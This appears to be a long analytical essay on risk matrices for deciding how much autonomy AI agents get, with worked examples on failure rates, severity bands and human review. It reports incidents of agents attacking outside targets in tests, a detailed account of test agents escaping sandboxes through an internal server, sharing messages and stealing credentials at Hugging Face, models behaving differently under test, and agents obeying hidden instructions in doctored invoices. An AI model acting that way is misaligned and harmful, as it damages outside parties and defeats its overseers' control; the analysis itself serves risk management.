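An agent's failure rate depends on the model, the task and the surroundings, and any of these can change after the assessor has filled in the grid. Honest measurements can differ widely, as they do for two of OpenAI's 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

In simulated security tests with the safeguards off, Astra carried out attacks outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI found the opposite order when it gave the models difficult or impossible tasks, also without the usual safeguards. Sol went beyond the targets it was allowed to touch in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

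A third measurement covers more ordinary work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by a software security company, relays results from an OpenAI simulation of 54,218 tasks. Astra drew 34 serious flags and Sol drew 73. That is about one per 1,600 tasks (0.06%) for Astra, and one per 740 for Sol if it ran the same number. This sample is large enough to support a low rating, since the 95% upper bound for Astra is about 0.08%. But the totals don't show a change in the kind of failure, as Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

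On the example grid, an assessor who took the scope test at face value would put Astra in band 1. The 54,218 tasks would put it in band 2 and AISI's runs in band 5. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests count different things and push the model to different degrees. AISI set out to provoke a particular kind of behaviour that had already occurred in real incidents, so its rate is a poor guide to how often the model would fail at a company that wants help with invoices. AISI also cautions that a model may act differently once it notices signs of a simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) qualifies the reassuring results too, warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. To choose a band, the assessor has to decide which test most resembles the work, and the grid has no place to record that decision.

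AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability. If a company tests an agent under a low limit and deploys it under a high one, the test results won't exactly reflect the deployed agent's ability.

Replacing the model makes more of the old evidence obsolete. A company that reached 3,000 error-free payments under Sol and then switched to Astra would have to decide how much of that record still counts. At 200 payments a day, it could start again and reach 3,000 within three weeks. With weekly migrations, the vendor will have replaced the model many times before the agent completes its first few hundred runs.

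Hostile inputs are the hardest case, because somebody chooses them. Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their study and measured only natural variation and accidental faults. Consider an agent that pays invoices of $20,000. It makes a mistake on 0.05% of honest invoices, but it obeys hidden instructions in 30% of the invoices that a fraudster has doctored. The overall rate is

(share honest × 0.05%) + (share doctored × 30%)

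If one invoice in 10,000 is doctored, the rate is 0.053%, the score is 2 × 4 = 8, and someone audits the payment later. If one in 100 is doctored, the same agent has a rate of 0.35% and a score of 3 × 4 = 12, and a human has to approve the payment first. Fraudsters who learn that the trick works will also send more of these invoices, and they have most reason to target companies that don't check payments in advance. So the likelihood of an attack depends partly on the tier that the grid assigns.

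### Autonomy as both input and output

The Singapore framework has a similar dependence. IMDA lists an agent's autonomy among the causes of failure, because an agent that picks its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a procedure. But a tiering grid uses the likelihood of failure to decide how much autonomy to grant, so the assessor has to assume a level of autonomy before estimating that likelihood.

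Acting alone, the agent makes a mistake on 2% of supplier payments, which scores 4 × 3 = 12, so the company has a human approve each one. If the human catches 97 of every 100 mistakes, only 0.06% of payments go wrong. A year later the company reviews its ratings against this record and puts payments in band 2. The new score is 2 × 3 = 6, so the company replaces the approval step with an audit afterwards. Mistakes go back up to 2%, and the company restores the approval step at the following year's review. The tier alternates every year, although neither the agent nor the work has changed.

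The company can avoid this loop by always rating the agent as if it acted alone. IMDA's wording allows this. IMDA says an agent's autonomy depends on how much its instructions leave to its own judgment and how much humans are involved, but it mentions only the instructions when it describes autonomy as a cause of failure. An organisation could settle the instructions first, rate the likelihood of failure with no human involved, and then use the grid to decide where a human should step in. IMDA avoids the loop more simply in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. There it tells organisations to set the agent's autonomy according to how sensitive the data is and how critical the task is, neither of which depends on the agent's failure rate.

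Rabanser and colleagues also start with the agent on its own. They think human review has served as a backstop, letting coding assistants spread despite imperfect reliability, and they want the reliability requirement to rise as human oversight decreases. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

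Even if the company rates the agent as if it acted alone, a second loop remains, because the tier also affects which failures people notice. When a human approves every payment, that person sees nearly all of the mistakes. When the agent acts alone, the company may hear only from suppliers who complain. If 10,000 unsupervised actions include 50 failures (0.5%) and outsiders report one in ten, the company records only 5 (0.05%) and rates the agent one band too low. Giving an agent more freedom can therefore make it look reliable enough to justify that freedom. The fortnightly audits at Dayos limit this problem. If each covered 100 tickets, one audit with no failures would put an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, and a full year of such audits would lower it to about 0.12%.

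### Per action or per week

The likelihoods so far have been per action. On that basis, the database migration is the largest of the three risks in the example, with an expected loss of $1,000, compared with $40 for a supplier payment. But the company makes 200 payments a day, with an expected loss of $8,000 a day, and migrates only one database a week. Over a five-day week, the expected loss from payments is $40,000, 40 times the expected loss from the migration.

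The same confusion over units puts Cox's two fuel leaks in the wrong order. The military standard's highest frequency category has no upper limit, so it arguably includes both the leak that happens 840 times a week and the one that happens once. The matrix then ranks the leaks only by the size of a single spill.

The table shows the example grid's result for each unit of time. The likelihood is the chance of at least one failure in the period, and the loss is still the loss from one failure.

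| Unit | Payments: chance, bands, score | Migration: chance, bands, score | Expected loss, payments | Expected loss, migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 2%, 4 × 3 = 12 | 0.02%, 2 × 5 = 10 | $40 | $1,000 |
| One week | Almost 100%, 5 × 3 = 15 | 0.02%, 2 × 5 = 10 | $40,000 | $1,000 |
| One year | Almost 100%, 5 × 3 = 15 | 1.03%, 4 × 5 = 20 | $2.08 million | $52,000 |

The grid scores the payments higher than the migration per action and per week, but lower per year. Expected loss gives the opposite order per action and per year, so the grid ranks the two correctly only per week. The payments' score stops rising once a failure is practically certain, because the highest likelihood band includes both one failure a year and a thousand. The migration's likelihood continues to rise through the bands as the period gets longer.

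To decide whether a human should approve the next payment, a company needs the expected loss on that payment, because that is the most the approval can save. It needs the loss per week or per year to decide which process its engineers should improve first. Problems arise when the company uses one table for both decisions without stating the unit.

The National Interagency Fire Center's *Risk Assessment Matrix*, a US government matrix for aircraft safety and similar work, handles part of this by giving each likelihood word one meaning for an individual item and another for a fleet. "Occasional" means that an individual item will probably have the problem sometime, and that a fleet will have it several times. A comparable scale for agents would need to define what counts as an item. Suppose one copy of an agent handles 100 requests a day and fails on 0.01% of them. That copy fails about once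 in 100 days, but a company running 50 copies has a failure about every two days.

One task can also consist of many actions. If an agent takes 20 steps to complete a task, each with a 0.1% chance of a mistake that ruins the result, the task fails with probability

1 − 0.999²⁰ = 2%

Each step is on the border between bands 2 and 3, but the whole task is in band 4. IMDA describes how such mistakes build up in a supply chain, where an invented stock figure can later lead to orders for far too much or too little. An assessor who rates each tool call separately would approve every step of a task that a human should check.

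### Failures that happen together

Multiplying the expected loss on one payment by the number of payments gives the right average but doesn't show whether the losses cluster. If the 200 daily payments fail independently at a rate of 2%, four fail on a typical day, and ten or more fail on fewer than one day in 100. Suppose instead that the agent makes errors only when a supplier's software changes the layout of its invoices, which happens on 2% of days and makes the agent get all 200 payments wrong. The failure rate per payment is still 2% and the expected loss is still $8,000 a day, but about five days a year would each cost $400,000 and the other days would cost nothing.

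The example grid scores a payment 12 in both cases. If the company rated the day as a whole, the second case would score 4 × 5 = 20, because a $400,000 loss is in the highest severity band.

There are good reasons to expect failures to cluster when one model does the work of many people. Fifty clerks have different habits, and a clerk who misreads a new form spoils only their own work. Fifty copies of an agent share a model and usually the same instructions, so a form that confuses one will probably confuse many. An update to the model reaches every copy at once, and an attacker whose doctored invoice fools one copy has reason to send it to the others. IMDA adds that agents in a group often share memory and intermediate results, so one agent's mistake can spread to the rest, and that they work faster than human supervisors can intervene.

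The consistency scores from Rabanser and colleagues limit this argument somewhat. If a model passes a task on three attempts and fails it on two, its copies won't all fail on the same input. But their experiment repeated fixed tasks, and the bigger danger is a change in the environment that affects many tasks on the same day. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how strongly the failures of deployed copies are correlated.

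Clustered failures make even a simple count hard to interpret, as an incident at AISI shows. The institute ran one security exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet, and investigators catalogued 19 such actions. AISI attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that researchers traced all 19 to "a few connected behaviors". The 8% rate per run is an average over models that behaved very differently, and treating the 19 actions as separate events would overstate the evidence.

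Clustering weakens the rule of three in the same way. Suppose a company made 52,000 clean payments in a year, all to 40 suppliers with 40 invoice layouts. It has good evidence about those layouts but much less about a forty-first. The bound is 0.006% if each payment counts as one test and 7% if each layout does. The right figure for next year is somewhere between the two and depends on how many new suppliers the company takes on.

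### What deployment logs can settle

The best reply to all of this is that a working agent soon produces its own data. An agent that makes 200 payments a day makes about 4,000 in a month. If 80 of them are wrong, the failure rate is 2%, give or take 0.4 percentage points, and that whole range is inside band 4. This is much better evidence than a committee's opinion about whether failure is "possible" or "likely", and engineers who assess physical hazards often have less. For frequent actions, then, evidence is short only for the first few weeks. The company can start with a human approving everything, count the corrections, and relax the rule when the count justifies it.

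This works if somebody checks enough of the results to find the failures, and if the company keeps counting. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, because databases move, the formats that tools return change, and an agent can get worse even if nobody changes it. A new model, group of customers or kind of document calls for a new count. A record from ordinary business is also a poor guide to attacks, since a company that fraudsters haven't noticed yet will have a clean log.

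The method is weakest for actions like the migration. A company that runs one migration a week and sees no failures in a year has 52 clean runs, which give an upper bound of 5.6% on the failure rate. That would put the migration, the action with the highest stakes, in the same likelihood band as the payments, whose failure rate the company knows from thousands of cases. The grid would score the migration at 4 × 5 = 20 and require approval. The score would be lower only if someone supplied a lower failure rate from judgment, such as the 0.02% in the example.

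## Rating severity: how a grid handles rare catastrophes

A company that can't measure how often its agent fails at a migration can at least estimate what a failure would cost. But the example grid discards most of that estimate. It gives the migration, which could destroy $5 million of records, the same loss rating of 5 as an action that could lose $150,000.

### A top band with no ceiling

The example grid's highest loss band, "over $100,000", has no upper limit. At a failure rate of 0.02%, the action that could lose $150,000 has an expected loss of $30 and the migration has an expected loss of $1,000, yet both score 2 × 5 = 10. An action that could lose $5 billion at the same rate would also score 10, with an expected loss of $1 million.

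Open-ended top bands are common, because a scale with few categories has to put the worst outcomes somewhere. In Krisper's oil leak example, anything over 10 litres gets the top rating of 4, so a plane that leaks 100 litres and a tanker that spills a million get the same rating. Under the US military standard, an accident is Catastrophic whether it kills one person or a thousand. Impact scores for agents also have a maximum, which is 10 in Narayanan and Nagaraj's scale and 3 in the Cloud Security Alliance's.

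For the middle bands, a designer can choose one value to stand for the whole band. Losses in band 4 run from $10,000 to $100,000, so a value of about $32,000 is never wrong by more than a factor of about three. To see why this fails for the top band, suppose that losses above $100,000 follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities in which a few cases are enormous. The chance that such a loss exceeds x dollars is

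P(loss > x) = (100,000 ÷ x)ᵅ

The number α is the tail index. If it is 2, losses over $1 million make up a hundredth of the losses in the band. If it is 1, they make up a tenth. For an index above 1, the average loss in the band is

mean = 100,000 × α ÷ (α − 1)

| Tail index | Median loss in the band | Mean loss in the band | Share of losses over $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $141,000 | $200,000 | 0.04% |
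| 1.5 | $159,000 | $300,000 | 0.28% |
| 1.1 | $188,000 | $1.1 million | 1.4% |
| 1 | $200,000 | Infinite | 2% |

The typical loss hardly changes from row to row, while the mean rises from $200,000 to infinity. With an index of 1, losses ten times as large are a tenth as common, so each factor of ten adds the same amount to the mean, about $230,000, and the total grows without limit. With an index below 1, each factor of ten adds more than the one before.

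Past incidents are a poor guide to the mean. With an index of 1.1, about 93% of the losses in the band are smaller than the mean. If a company has had ten such losses, there is a 48% chance that none of them reached the mean of $1.1 million. In that case, the company would probably conclude that such losses cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

A company can't lose more than it owns, so in practice its own mean loss is finite, but it depends on the company's size. With a tail index of 1, the mean is about $560,000 for a firm that can lose at most $10 million, and about $1 million for one that can lose up to $1 billion. Customers, suppliers or insurers bear any loss above the limit, though they had no part in filling in the grid.

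Nobody seems to have estimated a tail index for losses caused by AI agents, so these figures show only how much the results depend on it. Other measures of risk have the same problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions two that start from a full distribution of losses. Value at risk is the loss that a company exceeds only, say, 1% of the time, and conditional value at risk is the average loss in that worst 1% of cases. Under a Pareto tail, conditional value at risk is three times value at risk if the index is 1.5 and eleven times if it is 1.1. The paper also notes that historical data are sparse or absent for AI risks that are unlikely and severe. If a matrix states damage as a range, the designer at least has to write down a ceiling. The paper reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models accepts risk matrices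 and gives as an example one that states damage as a range in euros.

### The cell for unlikely catastrophes

A risk matrix rates rare catastrophes in the cell that combines the worst severity with the lowest likelihood. Edition 882C of the military standard, as reproduced by Krisper, rates a catastrophic but improbable hazard as a Medium risk. The 2012 edition, which GlobalSpec lists as still in force in amended form, also rates it Medium. It gives the same rating to improbable hazards in the next two severity categories, so a very unlikely accident that kills people ranks with a very unlikely one that makes somebody miss a day's work. An official still has to accept a Medium risk, but the system's users don't have to formally agree to it, as they do for a Serious risk.

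Cox's conditions are less cautious because they turn the whole bottom row green. This does limited harm on his scale, where severity can't exceed 1, so no risk in the lowest-likelihood, highest-severity cell of a five-by-five matrix can be larger than 0.2. In the example grid, the same cell covers likelihoods down to zero and losses with no upper limit. One action in it could have an expected loss of a fraction of a cent, while another could have a 0.009% chance of losing $500 million, which is an expected loss of $45,000. Both actions score 5, so the agent can take either one alone.

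Adding severity bands would help in the second-lowest likelihood row but not in the lowest. If the designer added a band 6 for losses over $1 million, the migration would score 2 × 6 = 12, and a human would have to approve it. In the lowest row, an action would need a severity rating of 12 to reach that score. If each new band started at ten times the loss of the previous one, band 12 would start at $1 trillion.

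A green cell also means something different in a grid that sets agent autonomy than in a safety engineer's risk matrix. Safety engineers use the levels to decide which hazards to fix first, and someone has at least written down each hazard in a green cell. In an autonomy grid, green means that nobody reviews the action before the agent takes it. The audit tier is not much better for a catastrophe, because the auditor reads the log only afterward. If a data migration destroys records, the auditor can stop the next such migration, but the records are already lost.

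### Whether severity should come before likelihood

One way to deal with this cell is to rate the worst outcome first and consider likelihood only if that outcome is tolerable. The 1977 edition of the military standard did something similar in early design, and the Cloud Security Alliance leaves likelihood out altogether.

The case for this rests on how little anyone knows about rare events. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes introduce "debatable assumptions" and may yield a very broad range instead of a clear line. It recommends that developers leave a margin of safety and err on the side of caution when data are scarce. The paper covers the most advanced AI models and harms such as biological weapons. It still advises developers to estimate likelihood, state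 the uncertainty, and supplement the numbers with qualitative judgment.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, traces a stricter version to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. These treaties prohibit some risks whatever the odds. Jackson and colleagues also explain why the methods that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate the odds fit AI badly. Those methods assume that engineers can identify in advance how a system might fail, but AI systems in open-ended environments can fail in ways that nobody listed.

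The argument carries over fairly well to an agent at an ordinary company. The company can work out from its accounts what losing the customer database would cost, but it would need decades of migrations to show that the failure rate is under 0.1%. In the example grid, the likelihood rating lets the agent go ahead, even though it has weaker evidence than the severity rating. Another reason, unrelated to evidence, is that a company can correct its ratings after a bad payment only if the payment doesn't bankrupt it.

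A sceptic can reply that almost any action could conceivably end in catastrophe. For example, an agent could send a calendar invitation to the wrong Maria, who works for a competitor. The meeting's title could reveal a planned merger, causing the share price to jump and the deal to collapse. If the worst imaginable outcome decides the tier, invitations and almost every other action need approval. Approvals would then stop working, because reviewers don't read carefully when almost every request is fine. If 0.02% of migrations fail, an approver will see about 5,000 good requests for each bad one. IMDA warns that continuous oversight leads to alert fatigue and automation bias (the habit of trusting whatever the machine proposes). It advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers overrule the agent and how fast they respond.

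The published grids give some support to both positions. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which lets a single high score set the tier, puts most of its typical agents in the top one. Dayos also ignores likelihood but puts only a tenth of its tickets in the strictest tier, probably because it asked how bad it would be if the agent got a ticket wrong. For a password reset, the natural answer is that someone has to reset the password again.

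Suppose one password-reset request in 10,000 comes from an impostor, and one such impostor in 50 goes on to steal the customer database, at a cost of $5 million. The chance per reset is one in 500,000. An assessor who ignores anything rarer than one in 1,000 rates the worst case as a few minutes' lost work, while one who ignores only what is rarer than one in a million rates it at $5 million. Nobody can rate a "plausible" worst case without a cut-off like these. Giving severity priority therefore still requires a judgment about likelihood, but makes it part of choosing the scenario, where people seldom write it down.

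The sceptic's objection is strongest when the harm comes at the end of a long chain of events. Deleting a database or wiring a large sum can cause a catastrophe directly if the action goes wrong. Putting severity first has little downside for such direct harms, because they are few and easy to recognise. Harms at the end of a chain are more difficult, and the Hugging Face breach described below was one of these.

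### Whether anyone can undo the action

Some proposals prioritize irreversibility instead of severity, or combine the two. Published schemes put reversibility in different places, and its placement changes how much effect it has.

| Scheme | Where reversibility enters | Effect of an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | One of five factors in impact | Raises impact by an unstated amount; IMDA separately recommends human approval |
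| Dayos | A question of its own, next to severity | Pushes the ticket towards the strictest tier |
| Satta Chiris and Mishra | One dimension in a weighted average | Adds at most 10 points out of 100, if there are ten dimensions of equal weight |
| *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* | One of twelve dimensions | Enough alone for the top tier |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Part of the tool score | Adds 2 points out of 38 for each such tool, up to a limit |

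IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily be moved after a mistake, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It adds that a change is hard to reverse if it creates obligations, such as a contract or a sale. Treating reversibility as part of impact makes sense if impact means the loss that remains after any possible repair. If a bank returns a mistaken $50,000 payment the next day, the loss is little more than the time spent on the phone.

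The trouble is that the repair may fail. Suppose the company keeps a backup of its customer database, and restoring it after a botched migration costs $20,000. On paper the loss drops from band 5 to band 4 and the score from 10 to 8. If there is a 5% chance that the backup doesn't work, the average loss is

0.95 × $20,000 + 0.05 × $5,000,000 = $269,000

which is back in band 5. An assessor who writes "reversible" has rounded that 5% down to zero.

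Rating reversibility separately from severity keeps it visible, but the scheme then needs a rule for when the two ratings diverge. Dayos's tiers assume that the worst mistakes are also the hardest to undo. A reply to a status inquiry is trivial, but nobody can unsend it. A new version of a live program could cause great harm, though engineers may be able to restore the old one in a minute. The tier descriptions cover neither case. Requiring approval for every irreversible action would stop the agent each time it sent an email, so the rule should apply only above some minimum severity.

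### The Hugging Face breach, rated in hindsight

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) that OpenAI had tested and validated. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software from an internal server that did. They chained previously unknown flaws in that server to get online, then found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed. By 11 July they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and the next day they collected passwords and keys from machines in four regions.

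The agents also coordinated by leaving messages for each other on the server, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

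A few days earlier, on 4 July, the agents' activity had crashed the software server. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, and someone had to decide whether the tests could resume, which was a good time for a rating. The table shows how an assessor with the example grid might have rated one run of one agent. These ratings are hindsight judgments, and OpenAI mentions no such rating in its summary.

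| What the assessor believes | Likelihood | Loss | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only OpenAI's test systems are at risk, and damage is rare | 0.01% to 0.1% (2) | $10,000 to $100,000 (4) | 8 | Audit |
| An agent could attack an outside company, but the sandbox makes this almost impossible | Under 0.01% (1) | Over $100,000 (5) | 5 | Alone |
| An agent could attack an outside company, and this is rare | 0.01% to 0.1% (2) | Over $100,000 (5) | 10 | Audit |
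| Agents have already got out of their sandboxes onto the internet | 0.1% to 1% (3) | Over $100,000 (5) | 15 | Approval |

An assessor who trusted the sandbox would most likely have let the run go ahead. One who imagined an attack on another company but thought it nearly impossible would have asked for less oversight than one who worried only about damage to the test systems. The actual oversight was also roughly an audit afterwards. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face.

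The facts needed for the strictest rating existed. Agents had reached the internet on 26 May. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team had seen this and the message board by late May, but says the leaders who handled the July crash didn't know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. The 0.1% to 1% in the table is still a guess, because calculating a rate from a few escapes requires the number of runs.

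Approval might not have helped much either. A person asked to approve the run would have seen a hacking exercise chosen by OpenAI's own researchers, with no mention of breaking into Hugging Face. Approving each step would have been impossible. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which would take 293 hours to read at one minute each. Monitoring during the run could have worked. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

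Other grids would have given mixed results. IMDA's impact factors give an agent with only sandboxed or internal tools as an example of lower risk, and on paper the test agents fitted that description. ARC would have put them in its top tier because they ran with no human involved. A rule that put severity first would probably have caught them too, since OpenAI was running capable agents, with reduced safeguards, on exercises in breaking into software. But a rule limited to direct harms would have missed the case, because the harm came at the end of a chain of events that began with installing software.

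That chain happened, though the sceptic would have called it far-fetched. That doesn't mean every task that installs software belongs in the top tier. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often the model compromises infrastructure during these exercises, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. On the example grid, that is a drop of two likelihood bands. A grid without likelihood would have treated the tests and ordinary use alike, even though the same chain was much more likely in the tests.

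A court is now being asked whether a reasonable assessor should have foreseen the hack. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and the complaint calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (CBS News) reports the state's argument that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and the company's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. A plaintiff has an incentive to call a disaster foreseeable after it has happened, though OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

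The complaint also alleges, according to IBTimes UK, that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents in testing, but had made only 27 public. No court has tested this claim, and not all the cases were successful attacks. If the number is right, an outside assessor who relied on published incidents would have counted only about a third of them. In one alleged case, on 20 September, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run, which continued for two hours before a human stopped it. OpenAI had already strengthened its security by then, so an assessor who had moved sandbox escapes back to the lowest band after the summer's repairs would have done so too early.

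The severity of the breach is easier to rate than to measure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with public models. Its investigators later found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets, apparently related to the hacking exercises. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, and OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July. That request is the only public dollar figure, and the real loss may be far smaller. But with two companies' investigations and OpenAI's delayed training runs to pay for, the loss is very probably over $100,000, which makes it a 5. Forlini suggests that a similar escape could one day hit a bank or a hospital, which would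 also be a 5.

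## Whether a rough sort is good enough to assign autonomy

A company uses a tiering grid to decide whether somebody should check an action before the agent takes it. For the contract renewal, the company needs to know whether the risk is large enough to be worth a reviewer's time, not whether it is the company's second-largest risk or its tenth. Most critics of risk matrices ask how well the tables rank risks, so a defender can accept nearly everything they say and still hold that a rough sort into three tiers is good enough.

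### What the defenders say

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues at length that a rough sort is good enough. He co-wrote a handbook on security risk management and helped build a risk-assessment product, so he isn't neutral. He accepts all of Cox's criticisms and adds that matrices leave out the time frame. But he argues that a risk in the "High" group needs attention, and that it hardly matters whether it ranks third or fourth. He says that choosing what to do about it is the manager's job, and that the discussion while filling in the table is sometimes worth more than the rating.

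Cox advises people to use risk matrices "with caution" and to explain the judgments behind them, but he doesn't call for abolishing them. Talbot quotes him as conceding that matrices are too common and convenient for people to want to stop using them. One of Cox's conditions, that every red risk must be larger than every green one, is closer to a test of sorting than of ranking.

Most of the professional literature takes a position between the two. Elmontsri, a public health researcher who examined the matrix used in England's National Health Service, finds matrices helpful as long as each organisation adapts their design and size to its needs. Childs (2022), a process safety engineer, argues in *Risk Assessment Matrices* that careful construction and procedures can improve a matrix and make its users more consistent. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, an article in *Safety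 Science*, reviews ways to show uncertainty in such diagrams and proposes new ones.

Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, are less hopeful, and their evidence counts particularly against the threshold defence. When assessors rated hazards in public leisure activities, including travel, they sometimes gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after lengthy reflection and learning. If two assessors put an action on opposite sides of the threshold, one of them is wrong about whether it needs human involvement.

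Talbot expects independent teams to reach similar ratings if they define their risks and scales well, though he doesn't test this. He wants every risk statement to name a consequence, an asset, a source and an event. "The migration fails" would have to become something like "The agent runs the migration on the live database instead of a copy and destroys customer records, which costs $5 million." This should help, but Ball and Watt trace the scatter in ratings to assessors' worldviews and beliefs, which clearer wording doesn't change, although people may disagree less about a wrong payment than about a dangerous hobby.

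Talbot says that most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix in isolation, and that a matrix should support decisions, not make them. This is his most important condition, and it is harder to meet with an AI agent. In a workshop, a manager who sees the payment scored 12 and the migration 10 can object that the ranking looks wrong. Nobody is there to object when software reads the score, as Microsoft's sample script reads the risk label.

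The ease of using a matrix is also less of an advantage than it seems. An article from the information company Wolters Kluwer argues that time spent deciding whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping possible accidents and checking that the critical controls work. At OpenAI in July, that would have meant checking whether the software server gave the test agents a route to the internet. Wall argues that even without data, experts are more useful for building a quantitative model than for picking cells.

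### The example grid against a threshold

Suppose that a review costs $10 of someone's time and catches half of all failures. It then saves half of the expected loss, so it pays for itself when the expected loss is above $20. In general,

threshold = cost of a review ÷ share of failures it catches

| Action | Expected loss | Saved by a review | Net gain from a review | What the grid requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
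| Supplier payment | $40 | $20 | $10 | Approval |
| Contract renewal | $810 | $405 | $395 | Approval |
| Database migration | $1,000 | $500 | $490 | Audit afterwards |

All three actions deserve a review. The tie between the payment and the renewal does no harm, because a human sees both. The migration's low score is a problem because it leads to only an audit afterwards, which can't restore the records. By not reviewing migrations first, the company forgoes an average of $490 per migration, or about $25,000 a year.

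The same test works for every cell. A cell is safe if all its risks are on the same side of $20 and the grid treats them accordingly.

| Expected losses in the cell | Number of cells | What the grid requires |
|---|---|---|
| All above $20 | 6 | Approval for all 6 |
| All below $20 | 10 | No approval for any |
| Some above and some below | 9 | Approval for 2, audit for 5, nothing for 2 |

The grid makes no mistakes in the first two rows. Range compression, the flaw that gives very different risks the same score, is therefore harmless in 16 of the 25 cells. It causes errors only in cells that straddle the threshold, where some actions deserve a review and others don't.

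Most of the mistakes in the other nine cells are small. In the two that require approval, the expected loss is at least $10, so a needless review wastes at most $5. In four others, the expected loss can't exceed $100, so skipping a review costs at most $40. In another, skipping a review costs at most $490. The cost of a mistake has no limit in the remaining two cells, which are in the open-ended top loss band. The migration is in one of them. The other is for the worst and least likely failures, and the agent acts alone there. Reviewing an action in that cell with a 0.009% chance of losing $500 million would be worth about $22,500.

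A rough sort is therefore good enough for most of the grid, but not where mistakes are most expensive. Even small mistakes add up if the agent repeats them. Losing $40 on an action it takes 200 times a day costs $8,000 a day.

In contrast, safety engineers Wilkinson and David (2009) argue in *Back to Basics* that matrices are for comparing risks with one another, for example within a single system, and not for deciding whether a single risk is tolerable. Their warning applies to the example grid because nobody derived its cut-off of 12 from the cost of a review, so its fairly good fit with a $20 threshold is luck. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, advises companies to calibrate matrices so that they lead to consistent decisions, and says that each facility and process needs its own.

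The threshold for review can also change while the grid stays the same. If tired reviewers catch only one failure in ten, a review is worth its cost only when the expected loss is above $100. The renewal is still above that threshold, but the payment, which is in the same cell, is not. The company would lose $6 on each payment review, or $1,200 a day, until somebody changed the grid.

### Where a reviewer's time does the most good

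The threshold rule assumes that the company has enough reviewers to check everything above the line. Often it has too few, and then it needs to know which reviews would reduce risk the most. Cox argues that the categories in a risk matrix can't guide an effective allocation of resources. The UK Ministry of Defence, however, recommends using the matrix to target resources at risk reduction while equipment is in service.

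Talbot agrees with Cox on this point. In his example, staff slip on water leaking from a kitchen pipe. Assessors first rate a minor injury "Unlikely", then find more than seven cases in ten years of incident reports and raise the risk from Very Low to Low. Talbot calls it folly to decide spending from that rating alone, because a plumber could probably fix the leak cheaply.

Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, used simulations to compare simple formulas, such as probability times impact, with the best possible way to spend a budget. For the same money, the formulas sometimes achieved only 60% of the maximum risk reduction, even though he had picked conditions that favoured them. Ranking the options by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100% of the maximum, except with the smallest budgets. Better bands would not solve this problem,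 since even an exact expected loss doesn't show what a control costs or how much it reduces risk.

For agents, the scarce resource is the reviewer's time. A reviewer's minute still costs $1 in the table, but each action now has its own review time and share of failures caught, both invented.

| Action | Expected loss | Time to review | Failures caught | Loss prevented | Prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
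| Supplier payment | $40 | 10 minutes | 50% | $20 | $2.00 |
| Contract renewal | $810 | 30 minutes | 80% | $648 | $21.60 |
| Database migration | $1,000 | 60 minutes | 5% | $50 | $0.83 |

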